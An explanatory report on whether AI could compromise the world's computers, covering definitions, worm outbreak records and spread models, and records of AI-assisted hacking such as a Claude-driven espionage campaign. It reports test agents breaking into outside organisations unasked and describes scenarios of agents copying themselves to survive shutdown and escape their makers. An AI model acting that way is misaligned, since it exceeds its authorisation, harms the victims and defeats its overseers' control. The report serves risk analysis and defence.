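# Could AI compromise the world's computers, and what evidence would show it?

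## What would it mean for AI to have compromised the world's computers?

In computer security, a computer is compromised when someone or something can read, change or run things on it without permission. The claim that AI has compromised the world's computers, or soon could, extends this idea to nearly all computers, with an AI system as the intruder instead of a human. People who repeat the claim mean very different things by it. Some mean that criminals use chatbots to write scam emails. Others mean that a single company was broken into by an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses software tools to complete a task over many steps. In the most alarming version, AI systems control computers everywhere and nobody has noticed.

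Alan Turing, the British mathematician, suggested in a 1951 speech that machines might one day "take control" of society (CBS News, *Could AI really take over the internet?*), but the worry became a mainstream subject only in 2026. That spring Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, withheld a model named Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Over the summer, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. The sentence that drew the attention was his fear that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked machines controlled remotely (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says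 AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). The post in which Amodei shared the essay passed 70 million views within about three days, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews (*阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？*, 2026).

Security specialists objected almost at once. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security firm iVerify, said that taking over the whole internet would be expensive and nearly impossible, even for AI agents. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means operationally. Amodei had given few specifics about that.

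### Compromise, access and control

The public glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists nine definitions of *compromise* from various government documents. One defines it as a judgement, on the preponderance of the evidence, that an unauthorised disclosure or a violation of a system's security policy has occurred. Another includes violations in which disclosure, modification or loss *may* have occurred. The looser definition suits a security officer who must decide quickly whether to change passwords, but it is too loose for a claim about the world's computers, because it would let suspicion count as proof.

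The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* gives US government wording that ties compromise to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An intruder who copies a hospital's records breaches their confidentiality, even though the records are still correct. An intruder who changes a patient's recorded blood type breaches the records' integrity. The glossary at AMU Edge defines availability as being "accessible and usable upon demand", which the records no longer are if an intruder locks them and demands a ransom.

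Availability is also the property most likely to mislead, because a system can go down without an intruder. In 2024 a faulty software update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, as the Associated Press recalled in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, published by Hürriyet Daily News. No intruder was involved, so a worldwide outage is poor evidence of compromise. A compromise can also happen without an outage and could stay hidden, because an intruder who only reads data may cause no disturbance.

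The severity of a compromise depends on how deep it goes. With one ordinary user account, an intruder can see and do what that user can, such as reading their mail. With administrator rights, an intruder can open everyone's files on the machine, install programs, create accounts, switch off security tools and edit the machine's activity logs. In a company, one central administrator account may control thousands of computers. In a data centre, an intruder who controls the software that divides a physical server among many customers can reach all of their systems on that server. The deepest level is firmware, the code in a computer's components that starts the machine before the operating system loads. An intruder in the firmware can remain after the disk is wiped and the operating system is reinstalled. News reports use "compromised" for both a stolen email password and tampered firmware,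 so the number of compromised computers is a poor measure of severity.

AI control is a narrower term. It means that AI agents decide what a system does and the system's owners cannot remove them. A warehouse that an AI system runs for its owner is not under AI control as long as the owner can switch the AI system off. The definition is harder to apply to an agent that nobody has noticed, because the owners have not tried to remove it and might be able to if they knew it was there.

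### The layers of the world's computing

"The world's computers" covers several kinds of machine and service, which different people run and which fail in different ways.

Personal devices, the layer most readers know best, are hard to count. The "internet of things" (IoT) consists of connected objects such as cameras, meters and factory sensors. *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy* (Salivio, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm IoT Analytics of 21.1 billion such devices at the end of 2025, 45% of them in businesses. *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (Saunders, 2026) gives another research firm's figure for the same year, Analysys Mason's count of a little more than 4 billion connections. The two firms are presumably counting different things, but a fivefold gap is still a reason to distrust any claim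 about a percentage of the world's devices. Such counts also normally leave out phones, laptops and servers.

Servers are the computers that hold an organisation's records and answer requests from other machines. Many companies run their own, and many rent capacity in the data centres of a few cloud providers. Internet addresses give a rough idea of the concentration. In APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly survey from the Asia-Pacific address registry, Amazon's main network accounts for about 155 million addresses, or 5% of all those that networks announce under the older and still common address system. (Addresses are not machines, so this need not mean 5% of servers.)

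Routing gets data from one network to another. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on. In January 2026, APNIC counted about 77,900 networks announcing some 1.05 million blocks of addresses. About 11,400 of these networks carry traffic for others, and the rest carry only their own. Every network builds its own view of the routes, so there is no master table that an intruder could seize, and APNIC's figures reflect the view from one measuring point. Someone who tampers with routes can divert traffic or cut it off, but that does not give them access to the computers at either end.

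The Domain Name System turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. Its top level, the "root", is run by 12 independent organisations under 13 identifiers, according to their *FAQ*. The operators' live count showed 2,003 root server instances on 11 August 2026, according to the technology site Make Tech Easier. Computers may reuse the root's answers for up to two days, and typically fewer than one lookup in a hundred needs fresh contact with it. The Root Server Operators' *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026) lists three families of operating system, four name-server programs and hardware from several makers. The operators maintain this variety so that one faulty product cannot bring down the whole system. However, they do not say how much each product is used, so one of the four programs could account for nearly all the use.

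Computers rely on certificates and signed software updates to establish what to trust. A browser uses a certificate, which is a signed digital document, to check that it has reached a bank's real website and not an imitation. Similarly, a phone installs an update because the code carries its maker's digital signature. Anyone who takes over a certificate issuer or a maker's update system gains the trust of every computer that relies on it. A supply-chain attack reaches many victims through a product, update or component they all trust. The faulty update of 2024 was an accident, but it reached many computers in the same way.

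Under all of this lie firmware and the chips themselves, which owners seldom have any practical means of inspecting.

Industrial control systems use computers to run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. The security company Tufin defines them as systems that control industrial processes, such as manufacturing and distribution, or infrastructure assets. Water treatment plants use these systems, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that fixing software and building defences in water treatment can take years, as it can in schools and hospitals.

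Finally, owners keep some machines and data off every network, including certain military and laboratory computers and backup copies stored on a shelf. Nothing reaches them unless a person carries it in, perhaps on a memory stick or in a replacement part.

### Five claims

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from mixing up five claims. Here they are from weakest to strongest, each with an invented example.

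1. Systems have flaws that AI could exploit. *An AI model finds an old flaw in a popular web browser, and the browser's maker fixes it.*
2. People attack with AI's help, which is an AI-assisted attack. *A gang has a chatbot write the emails that trick a clerk into handing over a password.*
3. An AI agent breaks in unasked, which is an unauthorised AI intrusion. *An agent with orders to finish a sales report breaks into a supplier's database to get a missing figure.*
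4. AI agents spread and survive removal. *Agents copy themselves to servers in several countries, and new copies appear whenever a hosting company deletes one.*
5. AI controls infrastructure. *Agents decide which districts of a city get electricity, and the engineers who try to lock them out fail.*

The order reflects how much someone would have to show to support each claim, and events need not follow it. For example, a government could release self-spreading agents on purpose, in which case agents would be spreading without any unauthorised AI intrusion.

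By 2026, hardly anyone disputed that AI can find exploitable flaws. BBC Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse* recounts Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent AI sceptic, replied that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors, and pointed to an analysis by the security company Aisle in which small, cheap models could do much of the same work. His reply disputes the importance of one model, but if anything it strengthens the claim that AI can find flaws, because more people can use small, cheap models. To compromise a computer, an attacker still has to reach it and use a flaw before the owner installs the fix, so finding flaws in every major operating system does not mean that every computer has been compromised.

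AI-assisted attacks can be mistaken for attacks by AI acting on its own. Sabin describes how researchers at a firm called Calif used AI models to help build a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. It could hijack accounts on the messaging app WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. People chose to build this worm, and a worm of that sort can spread with no AI model inside it, so a headline about an "AI worm" would be misleading if it suggested that AI was acting on its own.

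The difference between an unauthorised AI intrusion and an AI-assisted attack is whether the people responsible for the agent intended the break-in, not how much skill it took. Ordinary people appear to care about this difference. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. Experts disagree about whether the agents of summer 2026 "went rogue" in any interesting sense. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, argued in Hürriyet Daily News that they had done what their training taught them to do, in badly secured test environments. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face an example of negligence. Even if both are right, the event still counts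 as an unauthorised AI intrusion, because the definition doesn't require the agent to have a motive. For the same reason, such an intrusion is not evidence that the agent was trying to escape its makers, or that it could have stayed out of their control if it had tried.

The claim about spreading adds that the AI stays outside its maker's control. In the same story, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, sketched how this might happen. An agent would get itself running on hardware its maker does not control, where nobody could unplug it, then hack more hardware or find money to pay for some. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further and describes hypothetical future models that prioritise their own survival and send themselves to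 networks around the globe.

The main objection concerns computing power. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the idea was completely unrealistic, since the smartest current models need massive data centres and few places could host them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that a traditional botnet runs on hijacked devices at little continuing cost, whereas an AI swarm needs a model and the computing power to run it. A commercial provider can monitor its customers and cut them off. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, remove that check, but the attacker still has to pay for the computing power. Aguirre's scenario partly answers the objection, because a capable enough agent might steal the hardware or the money, but someone would have to demonstrate that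 ability. Either way, the objection applies to whether agents could spread and survive, and leaves open whether they could break in.

Controlling infrastructure requires more than persisting on many computers. Agents could remain on thousands of rented servers for months without having any control over a city's water supply. Attacking infrastructure is also different from controlling it, though accounts of an AI "takeover" tend to conflate the two. An intruder needs only momentary access to black out a city once, but running the grid against its engineers' will requires access that survives everything they try, including pulling out cables and operating switches by hand.

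### Strength and scale

None of the five claims specifies a number of computers. How strong a claim is and how many machines it covers are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. DoNews reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department announced an operation with Germany and Canada against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers. That is about one in 7,000 of the connected devices that IoT Analytics counts, and criminals can build networks this large without AI. It would be far stranger for AI agents to run a pumping station in defiance of its owners, but that would involve only one site.

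In these terms, Amodei's warning is about agents that spread and persist on an enormous scale. He was forecasting what a swarm could become capable of, and did not write that this had already happened.

Global compromise, the claim worth testing, means that AI controls most systems in every layer of the world's computing. A botnet of a few million cameras would be too small to qualify, and a takeover of phones that left routing and power stations alone would miss whole layers. Requiring control of the "entire" world's computers would be too strict, because one clean machine, such as a laptop left unopened in its box since 2015, would refute the claim without addressing what people fear. For some layers the threshold is fairly definite. A majority would mean about 39,000 of the 77,900 networks that take part in routing, and at least seven of the twelve organisations that run the root of the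 naming system. For connected devices it would mean either 2 billion or more than 10 billion, depending on whose count one uses.

Global damage would require much less. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. He may well be right, and most of the world's computers could remain under their owners' control during such an attack.

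## How much of the world's computing has any outbreak reached?

No outbreak on record has come close to infecting half of the world's connected computers. The highest share usually quoted is about a tenth, for the Morris worm of November 1988, and that figure began as a guess. Paul Graham, a programmer who was there when people came up with it, recalled that someone guessed there were 60,000 computers on the internet and that the worm might have infected 10% of them. The guess of 60,000 was close to the counts in Lottor (1992), *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, which gives 56,000 hosts (computers with an internet address) in October 1988 and 80,000 the following January. The 10% guess, which works out at 6,000 infected machines, does not seem to rest on any count.

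### The record since 1988

Even for better-documented worms, the share of the internet infected is a rough estimate. The usual denominator comes from a survey that, from 1998 on, counted internet addresses with a name attached. ISC's *About the Internet Domain Survey* warns that a named address may have no machine behind it. The count can also be too low, because a whole office of PCs can share one address. The historical table *Internet growth* gives 125.9 million hosts for July 2001 and 171.6 million for January 2003. The later shares below use even rounder numbers: a billion PCs in 2008, a billion hosts in 2016 and 2017, and, for 2025 and 2026, two rival counts of connected devices, about 4 billion and 21.1 billion.

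| Outbreak | Machines infected | Vulnerable population | Share of connected machines | Speed | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000 (a guess) | Unknown; certain Unix machines | About 10% | Overnight | Computers and connections failed |
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 | Probably not much larger | 0.3% | Doubled every 37 minutes | Surge of probes to web servers |
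| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | Probably not much larger | 0.04% | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Networks and cash machines failed |
| Conficker, 2008 | About 9 million | Unknown; Windows PCs without a recent fix | About 1% | Millions in two months | Security companies' monitoring |
| Mirai, 2016 | About 600,000 at peak | Unknown; poorly secured cameras and routers | 0.06% | 65,000 in 20 hours | Floods of traffic knocked websites offline |
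| WannaCry, 2017 | 200,000 to 300,000 | Unknown; Windows machines without a recent fix | 0.02–0.03% | Mostly within a day | Ransom demands on screens |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No firm total; about 49,000 at one company | Unknown | At least 0.005% | Hours | Computers stopped working |
| BadBox 2.0, 2025 | Over 10 million | Does not apply: sold infected | 0.05–0.25% | Does not apply | Researchers traced advertising fraud |
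| Kimwolf, 2025 | About 1.8 million at peak | Unknown; mostly Android TV boxes | 0.01–0.05% | Reportedly millions almost overnight | Record-breaking floods of traffic |
| XCPE, 2026 | Over 1.3 million | Does not apply: sold infected | 0.006–0.03% | Does not apply | Researchers examined TV boxes |

The figures for Conficker, Mirai, WannaCry and NotPetya are widely repeated estimates from security companies, academics, police and the shipping company Maersk, NotPetya's best-known victim. They deserve less weight than the figures for Code Red and Slammer, which researchers measured in some detail.

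Two outbreaks outside the table may have reached larger shares. The ILOVEYOU email of 2000 is often said to have hit ten million PCs, perhaps a tenth of those online. It was not strictly a worm, because it needed people to open an attachment. Microsoft estimated that the Blaster worm of 2003 infected 8 million or more Windows machines, which would be around 4% of the host count at the time. That estimate was far above earlier outside ones, which suggests that published counts can be much too low.

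Counts of infected devices can also be too high. Home devices change internet address from time to time, so counting addresses over several weeks inflates the total. Researchers who took over one of Kimwolf's control domains in December 2025 logged 3.66 million addresses in all, but only about 1.83 million at the peak, according to Security Affairs' *Massive Android botnet Kimwolf infects millions, strikes with DDoS*. The gap is wider for Sality, a botnet that police and security companies disrupted in August 2026. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports more than 11 million addresses over its lifetime and at most a million machines at once. The network company Akamai, which helped with the American-led operation of March 2026, could only put Aisuru and Kimwolf, the two main targets, at between 1 million and 4 million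 devices.

The biggest device counts of recent years came from pre-installed malware rather than worms. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes more than 10 million Android devices infected this way. In the similar case of XCPE, Google concluded that a Chinese maker of TV boxes had planted the malware itself, according to *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026). People involved in the takedown expected it to cut the operators' access to another 10 million or more compromised devices. These cases show how many machines a criminal business can control, but they are little evidence of how quickly malware can spread.

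Kimwolf is closer to a worm. According to Krebs, it infected millions of TV boxes virtually overnight by reaching into home networks. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) alleges that Kimwolf and a second botnet, JackSkid, infected devices that firewalls traditionally shield from the rest of the internet. The number of hosts with public addresses is therefore no longer a safe upper limit on how many devices an outbreak can reach.

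Most of these outbreaks were discovered because their activity was conspicuous. At one point, Kimwolf's control servers ranked above Google in Cloudflare's traffic figures, according to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025). But an outbreak can continue long after it is noticed. Sality's infected machines passed instructions directly to each other, so there was no central server to seize. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) credits this design for Sality's long survival.

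### Why a worm's growth levels off

A worm's growth slows as it runs out of targets. The standard model is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines and N is the number of vulnerable machines, including those already infected. β is the rate at which one infected machine infects others when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. The term in brackets is the fraction of vulnerable machines still clean. It starts near 1, so growth is exponential at first. When half of the vulnerable machines are infected, each infected machine infects others at half the original rate, and growth slows to a stop as I approaches N.

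N is the number of machines a worm can infect, not the number of computers in the world. A worm that depends on a flaw in one database program cannot infect a machine that lacks the program or has the fix installed. Slammer infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines, which made up about 0.04% of the internet.

In the early phase, the infected population doubles every T = ln 2/β. Starting from a single machine, the worm reaches half of N after T × log2(N − 1), which is approximately T × log2(N) for large N. It would get there one doubling time sooner if growth stayed exponential, but growth slows as the supply of targets shrinks.

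Slammer is the best case to try this on because it spread fast and several research networks recorded it. It began slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 and attacked machines running Microsoft's SQL Server database software or a desktop version of it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. They saw 74,856 infected addresses. Rounding that to 75,000, log2(N) is about 16.2. Multiplying by 8.5 seconds, Slammer had infected half of its eventual victims in about 138 seconds on these inputs.

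The value for N is a lower bound, because a flaw in the worm kept some infected machines from contacting the researchers' monitors. This hardly affects the result. If the true number was 150,000 and T is held fixed, the time to reach half rises by one doubling, or 8.5 seconds.

The doubling time matters much more, and the published figures for it are not quite consistent. Moore and colleagues also state that each infected machine compromised about seven others per minute at the start, and treat this as equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds. Under the equation, seven per minute means a doubling time of about 5.9 seconds. Sixty seconds divided by seven is about 8.6, so they may have equated the average wait for one new victim with the doubling time. Their scanning figures, an average of 4,000 probes per second per copy spread over all 4.3 billion possible addresses, imply a longer doubling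 time of 9.9 seconds. This range of doubling times puts the halfway point anywhere between 96 and 161 seconds. The calculated figure of 138 seconds is reasonable, but nobody measured it. The best of the monitoring networks lost data about 2 minutes and 40 seconds in, and the others were too imprecise to date individual infections.

By the same equation, Slammer would have reached 90% of its targets after about 165 seconds. The researchers could establish that it passed 90% within ten minutes, and their data show its growth falling below the model's curve before then. Growth slowed because of network congestion, which the equation leaves out. Slammer was tiny, and each infected machine sent out copies as fast as its connection allowed. Infected machines on the same network were soon competing for bandwidth, and some networks failed under the load. If 75,000 copies had kept up the early average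 of 4,000 probes per second, they would have sent 300 million per second in total. The actual total peaked at just over 55 million per second, after about three minutes.

People responded too late to limit the spread. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), found that many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. That relieved the congestion, but by then almost every machine that could be infected had been. Slammer reached only 0.04% of the internet, but it led to cancelled flights, failures in Bank of America's cash machines and trouble with the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Most of the damage was an accidental result of the traffic, since Slammer carried no destructive instructions.

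### The worst case of 2002

The year before, some of the same researchers had predicted a worm this fast. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) argued that a well-designed worm could far outperform any yet seen, and that an attacker could reasonably expect to gain control of a million hosts, perhaps ten million.

They started with Code Red, which spread through Microsoft web servers on 19 July 2001. They fitted the logistic equation to records of its probes and estimated that each infected server initially infected about 1.8 others per hour. At that rate, infections would double every 23 minutes at first, but Moore and colleagues give 37 minutes. Under the equation, Code Red would reach half of its 359,000 victims after 7 hours at the faster rate or 11 at the slower one. The worm had nearly run out of targets when it switched itself off at midnight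 UTC, even though its copies picked targets at random and wasted many of their probes.

Staniford and colleagues then simulated better worm designs, each facing 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm that probed at roughly Code Red's pace took hours to spread. One that probed ten times as fast took less than an hour, and adding a head start and some coordination between copies cut this to about 15 minutes. They called this version a Warhol worm. They also calculated that a worm given all its likely targets in advance could infect about 3 million web servers in under 30 seconds. Finally, they described a slow worm that would hide in the ordinary traffic of a file-sharing network and might take over more than 10 million hosts with much less chance of detection.

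Slammer, released within months, bore out the paper's claim about speed. It spread about a hundred times faster than Code Red, without the planning that the paper envisaged. Bradner (2003), a columnist, wrote that the three researchers had met some scepticism on publication but had been "more than vindicated since then". In a 2004 follow-up, Staniford, Moore, Paxson and Weaver simulated a version of Slammer that was given its targets in advance. It infected 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds, according to a passage quoted in Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms*. They concluded that their earlier estimate of thirty seconds was far too long.

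After Slammer, the team had also warned that fast worms put even small groups of machines at risk, including those running software with 20,000 users or fewer. That prediction came true in March 2004, when the Witty worm attacked one company's security products and infected about 12,000 computers in half an hour.

The claim about reach has held up less well. Blaster and Conficker came close to ten million machines, and BadBox 2.0 passed that number, though it did not spread by itself. But ten million hosts, the worst case in the "own the Internet" paper, would have been only about 6% of the internet in July 2002, and at most a quarter of one per cent of devices in 2025. Nobody is known to have released the thirty-second worm.

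It is hard to say why not. Defences may have improved. Windows began to ship with its firewall switched on in 2004, and automatic updates became normal, both of which reduce N. Attackers may also have lost interest, because a botnet's owner earns money by renting out the machines, and a worm that shuts down networks worldwide in fifteen minutes is bad for that business. Both explanations are plausible, and the outbreak record isn't enough to tell which is right. The difference matters because only the first is much reassurance about an attacker with other aims.

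A worm that spreads quickly also does not necessarily keep control for long. After Slammer, one expert interviewed by IT World Canada accepted that a worse worm could bring down more of the internet, but thought the disruption would be short. Slammer had been easy to remove by restarting the server and then installing the fix or blocking the traffic. This is a fair point about worms that stay in a machine's memory and are easy to notice, but it is much less reassuring about malware like Sality, which remained in operation for 23 years.

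### Why the record is not a ceiling

Each worm in the table could break into machines only in ways its author had chosen before release, so the number of vulnerable machines, N, could only shrink after that as owners installed fixes. When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001, Staniford and colleagues estimated from its slower growth that the number of vulnerable machines was a little under 40% of what it had been on 19 July. A fix for the flaw Slammer exploited had been available for six months when the worm appeared, so its 75,000 victims were all machines whose owners had neglected to install it. A worm that exploited a flaw in more popular software, or a flaw with no fix, could have infected many more.

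Small mistakes also affected how far worms spread. The first version of Code Red infected few machines because of a programming error. Six days later, an almost identical version without the error infected 359,000. The first version's reach was therefore a poor guide to what such a worm could do.

The creators' aims also limited at least some outbreaks. Code Red was meant to overwhelm the White House website, which Science News reported it failed to do, and its creator had programmed it to stop spreading each month. The people behind XCPE wanted home internet connections to rent out and had no use for a power station. Slammer is harder to judge because nobody ever identified its creator or motive, but the flaw it used explains its size well enough.

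So the fact that no worm has infected a majority of computers is weak evidence that no worm could. Some people fear that AI agents could find new flaws as they spread. For a program that could do this, N would not be fixed, and the logistic curve would describe only one wave of the outbreak. The program would still face limits that the equation ignores, such as congestion and machines that no network reaches.

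The record is still some evidence that global compromise would be difficult. Attackers have had nearly four decades and strong financial motives, yet each of these outbreaks stayed within a narrow range of systems: certain Unix machines, Microsoft servers, Windows PCs, or cheap Android boxes. None also took control of the internet's routing or naming system. Slammer crashed some routers, but most of the large carriers' networks stayed up. Global compromise as defined earlier would require control across all of these layers, so a larger version of a past outbreak would not be enough.

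Another reason for caution is that the table can only include outbreaks that somebody noticed. Moore and colleagues pointed out that Slammer was conspicuous because it never stopped sending. If it had stopped after ten minutes, they thought, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and many infected machines might never have been found.

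## What do incident records and security audits show about attacks using AI?

In most break-ins, unlike worm outbreaks, an intruder gets into one organisation, steals or locks its data, and perhaps moves on to another. Security companies and government agencies have records of tens of thousands of such cases. Recent records show people using AI at every stage of an attack, mostly to do familiar things faster. Because people directed these attacks, they are AI-assisted attacks rather than unauthorised AI intrusions.

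### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case is a spying operation that Anthropic discovered among its users in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days tracing the operation and banning the accounts behind it.

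Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Copies of Claude surveyed several networks at once, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and made the most important decisions: whether to break into a network after surveying it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take.

It is not clear what the 80 to 90% is a percentage of. In one of two examples that Anthropic gives with timings, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way in, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, a database theft, Claude took two to six hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore contributed about 1% to 14% of the working time in these examples. Their share would presumably be lower if measured by individual commands, and it would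 be near 100% if measured by decisions to go ahead. The 80 to 90% estimate is a fair indication of how much labour the group saved, but a poor measure of how independently Claude acted.

Claude also made up some results, including passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group used mostly standard open-source tools and wrote its own code to connect them to Claude.

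Critics soon questioned the evidence. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other security teams look for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much out of models that were uncooperative and unreliable for everyone else. Anthropic also corrected the request count in its first announcement from thousands per second to thousands in total, often several per second. The company also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use AI too.

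These are good reasons not to rely on the exact percentages, or on the attribution to China, which outsiders cannot check. They are weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign took place. Anthropic had the records of what its own model did, and it admitted unflattering things, including that its safeguards failed for a time. A follow-up seven months later, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), added that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but it did not name the targets either.

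### What other attackers ask AI to do

GTG-1002 was unusual in using Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network it had already entered. Guru and her co-authors at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines in this way.

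Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the American telecoms company's yearly study of break-ins, includes a separate analysis of 793 banned Claude users over almost the same period. Verizon examined whether AI was helping people to do anything unusual. In the median case, ATT&CK already listed 55 pieces of malware or hacking tools that used the same technique. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect, but warned that this might be out of date by publication.

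This method misses AI agents' ability to combine techniques and decide what to do next, because ATT&CK lists individual techniques and has no entry for that ability. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, so it looked ordinary by that measure. It stood out because it had built software around Claude to carry an operation from one stage to the next.

Guru and her co-authors also gave each account a risk score. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scores do not predict whether an attack would succeed. In Verizon's version of the data, fewer than 1% of users were rated high or critical, so almost all the growth must be in the medium band. Still, Guru and her co-authors saw more low- and mid-skill users asking for help with live operations,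 which is more worrying than more chatbot-written malware would be. The data do not cover people who used other companies' models or open-weight ones, or hackers Anthropic never caught.

Other investigators have found malware that uses AI. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response business, describes QUIETVAULT, a password stealer spread through a supply-chain attack, which used AI tools already installed on victims' machines to help search for files. Google's researchers also found two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query a language model while they run. Verizon's review of the year mentions VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days, and calls it "a point of no return", which is hard to reconcile with the calm tone of the rest of the report.

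In a case from early 2026, AI gave less skilled attackers the reach of a larger team without making them much better at the difficult parts of an attack. Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. The attackers relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and moved on when a target was well defended.

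Government agencies have tended to write about AI crime in more general terms. In an essay appended to Verizon's report, the US Secret Service warns that autonomous systems can now carry out every stage of cybercrime, including laundering the proceeds, but it gives no cases or figures.

### How intruders get in, and how often AI is involved

Verizon's main dataset contains more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, meaning incidents in which an unauthorised party obtained data, at organisations in 145 countries. Some 31% of them began with an exploited software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Flaws thereby overtook stolen passwords, which fell from 22% to 13%. (Part of that fall comes from a change in Verizon's categories. Without it, the figure would have been 16%.)

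Mandiant found nearly the same share among its own clients, with exploited flaws in 32% of the cases where it could identify the way in. Phone calls that trick staff came second at 11%, and email phishing fell to 6%. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, responded to nine significant incidents in 2025, and seven began with an exploited flaw.

The ranking of entry routes depends on which attacks a report counts. The 2025 threat landscape report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, put phishing in all its forms at about 60% of entry routes and exploited flaws at about 21%. Mandiant's clients presumably call for help after serious intrusions, whereas ENISA also counts many lesser attacks.

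None of these percentages measures AI use. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the report, says that nearly a third of breaches start with exploited flaws "in an AI world", which could be misread as a measure of AI's involvement. But people have exploited software flaws for decades, and the same press release says the data predate the latest AI models.

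Estimates of AI's share of breaches conflict. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports, from a survey of 602 organisations that had suffered breaches, that 25% of malicious breaches were AI-enabled, a share 56% higher than the previous year's. Most of the AI-enabled attacks involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. Mandiant does not consider 2025 to be the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

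IBM and Mandiant could both be right. If a criminal clones an executive's voice to talk a help desk into resetting a password, IBM would presumably call the breach AI-enabled, while Mandiant could blame the help desk's procedures. IBM's figure also depends on victims knowing whether the attacker used AI, and often they can't tell, because an email written by a chatbot looks much like one written by a fluent human. The true share could be well above or below a quarter, and no dataset published so far is enough to determine it.

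Phishing made up 44% of the techniques involved when banned Claude users asked for help getting into a system. If AI made phishing of organisations much more effective, phishing should account for a larger share of breaches, but in Verizon's data its share stayed at 16%. This suggests that AI has not had that effect, but the evidence is indirect, and the number of victims can grow while the share stays the same.

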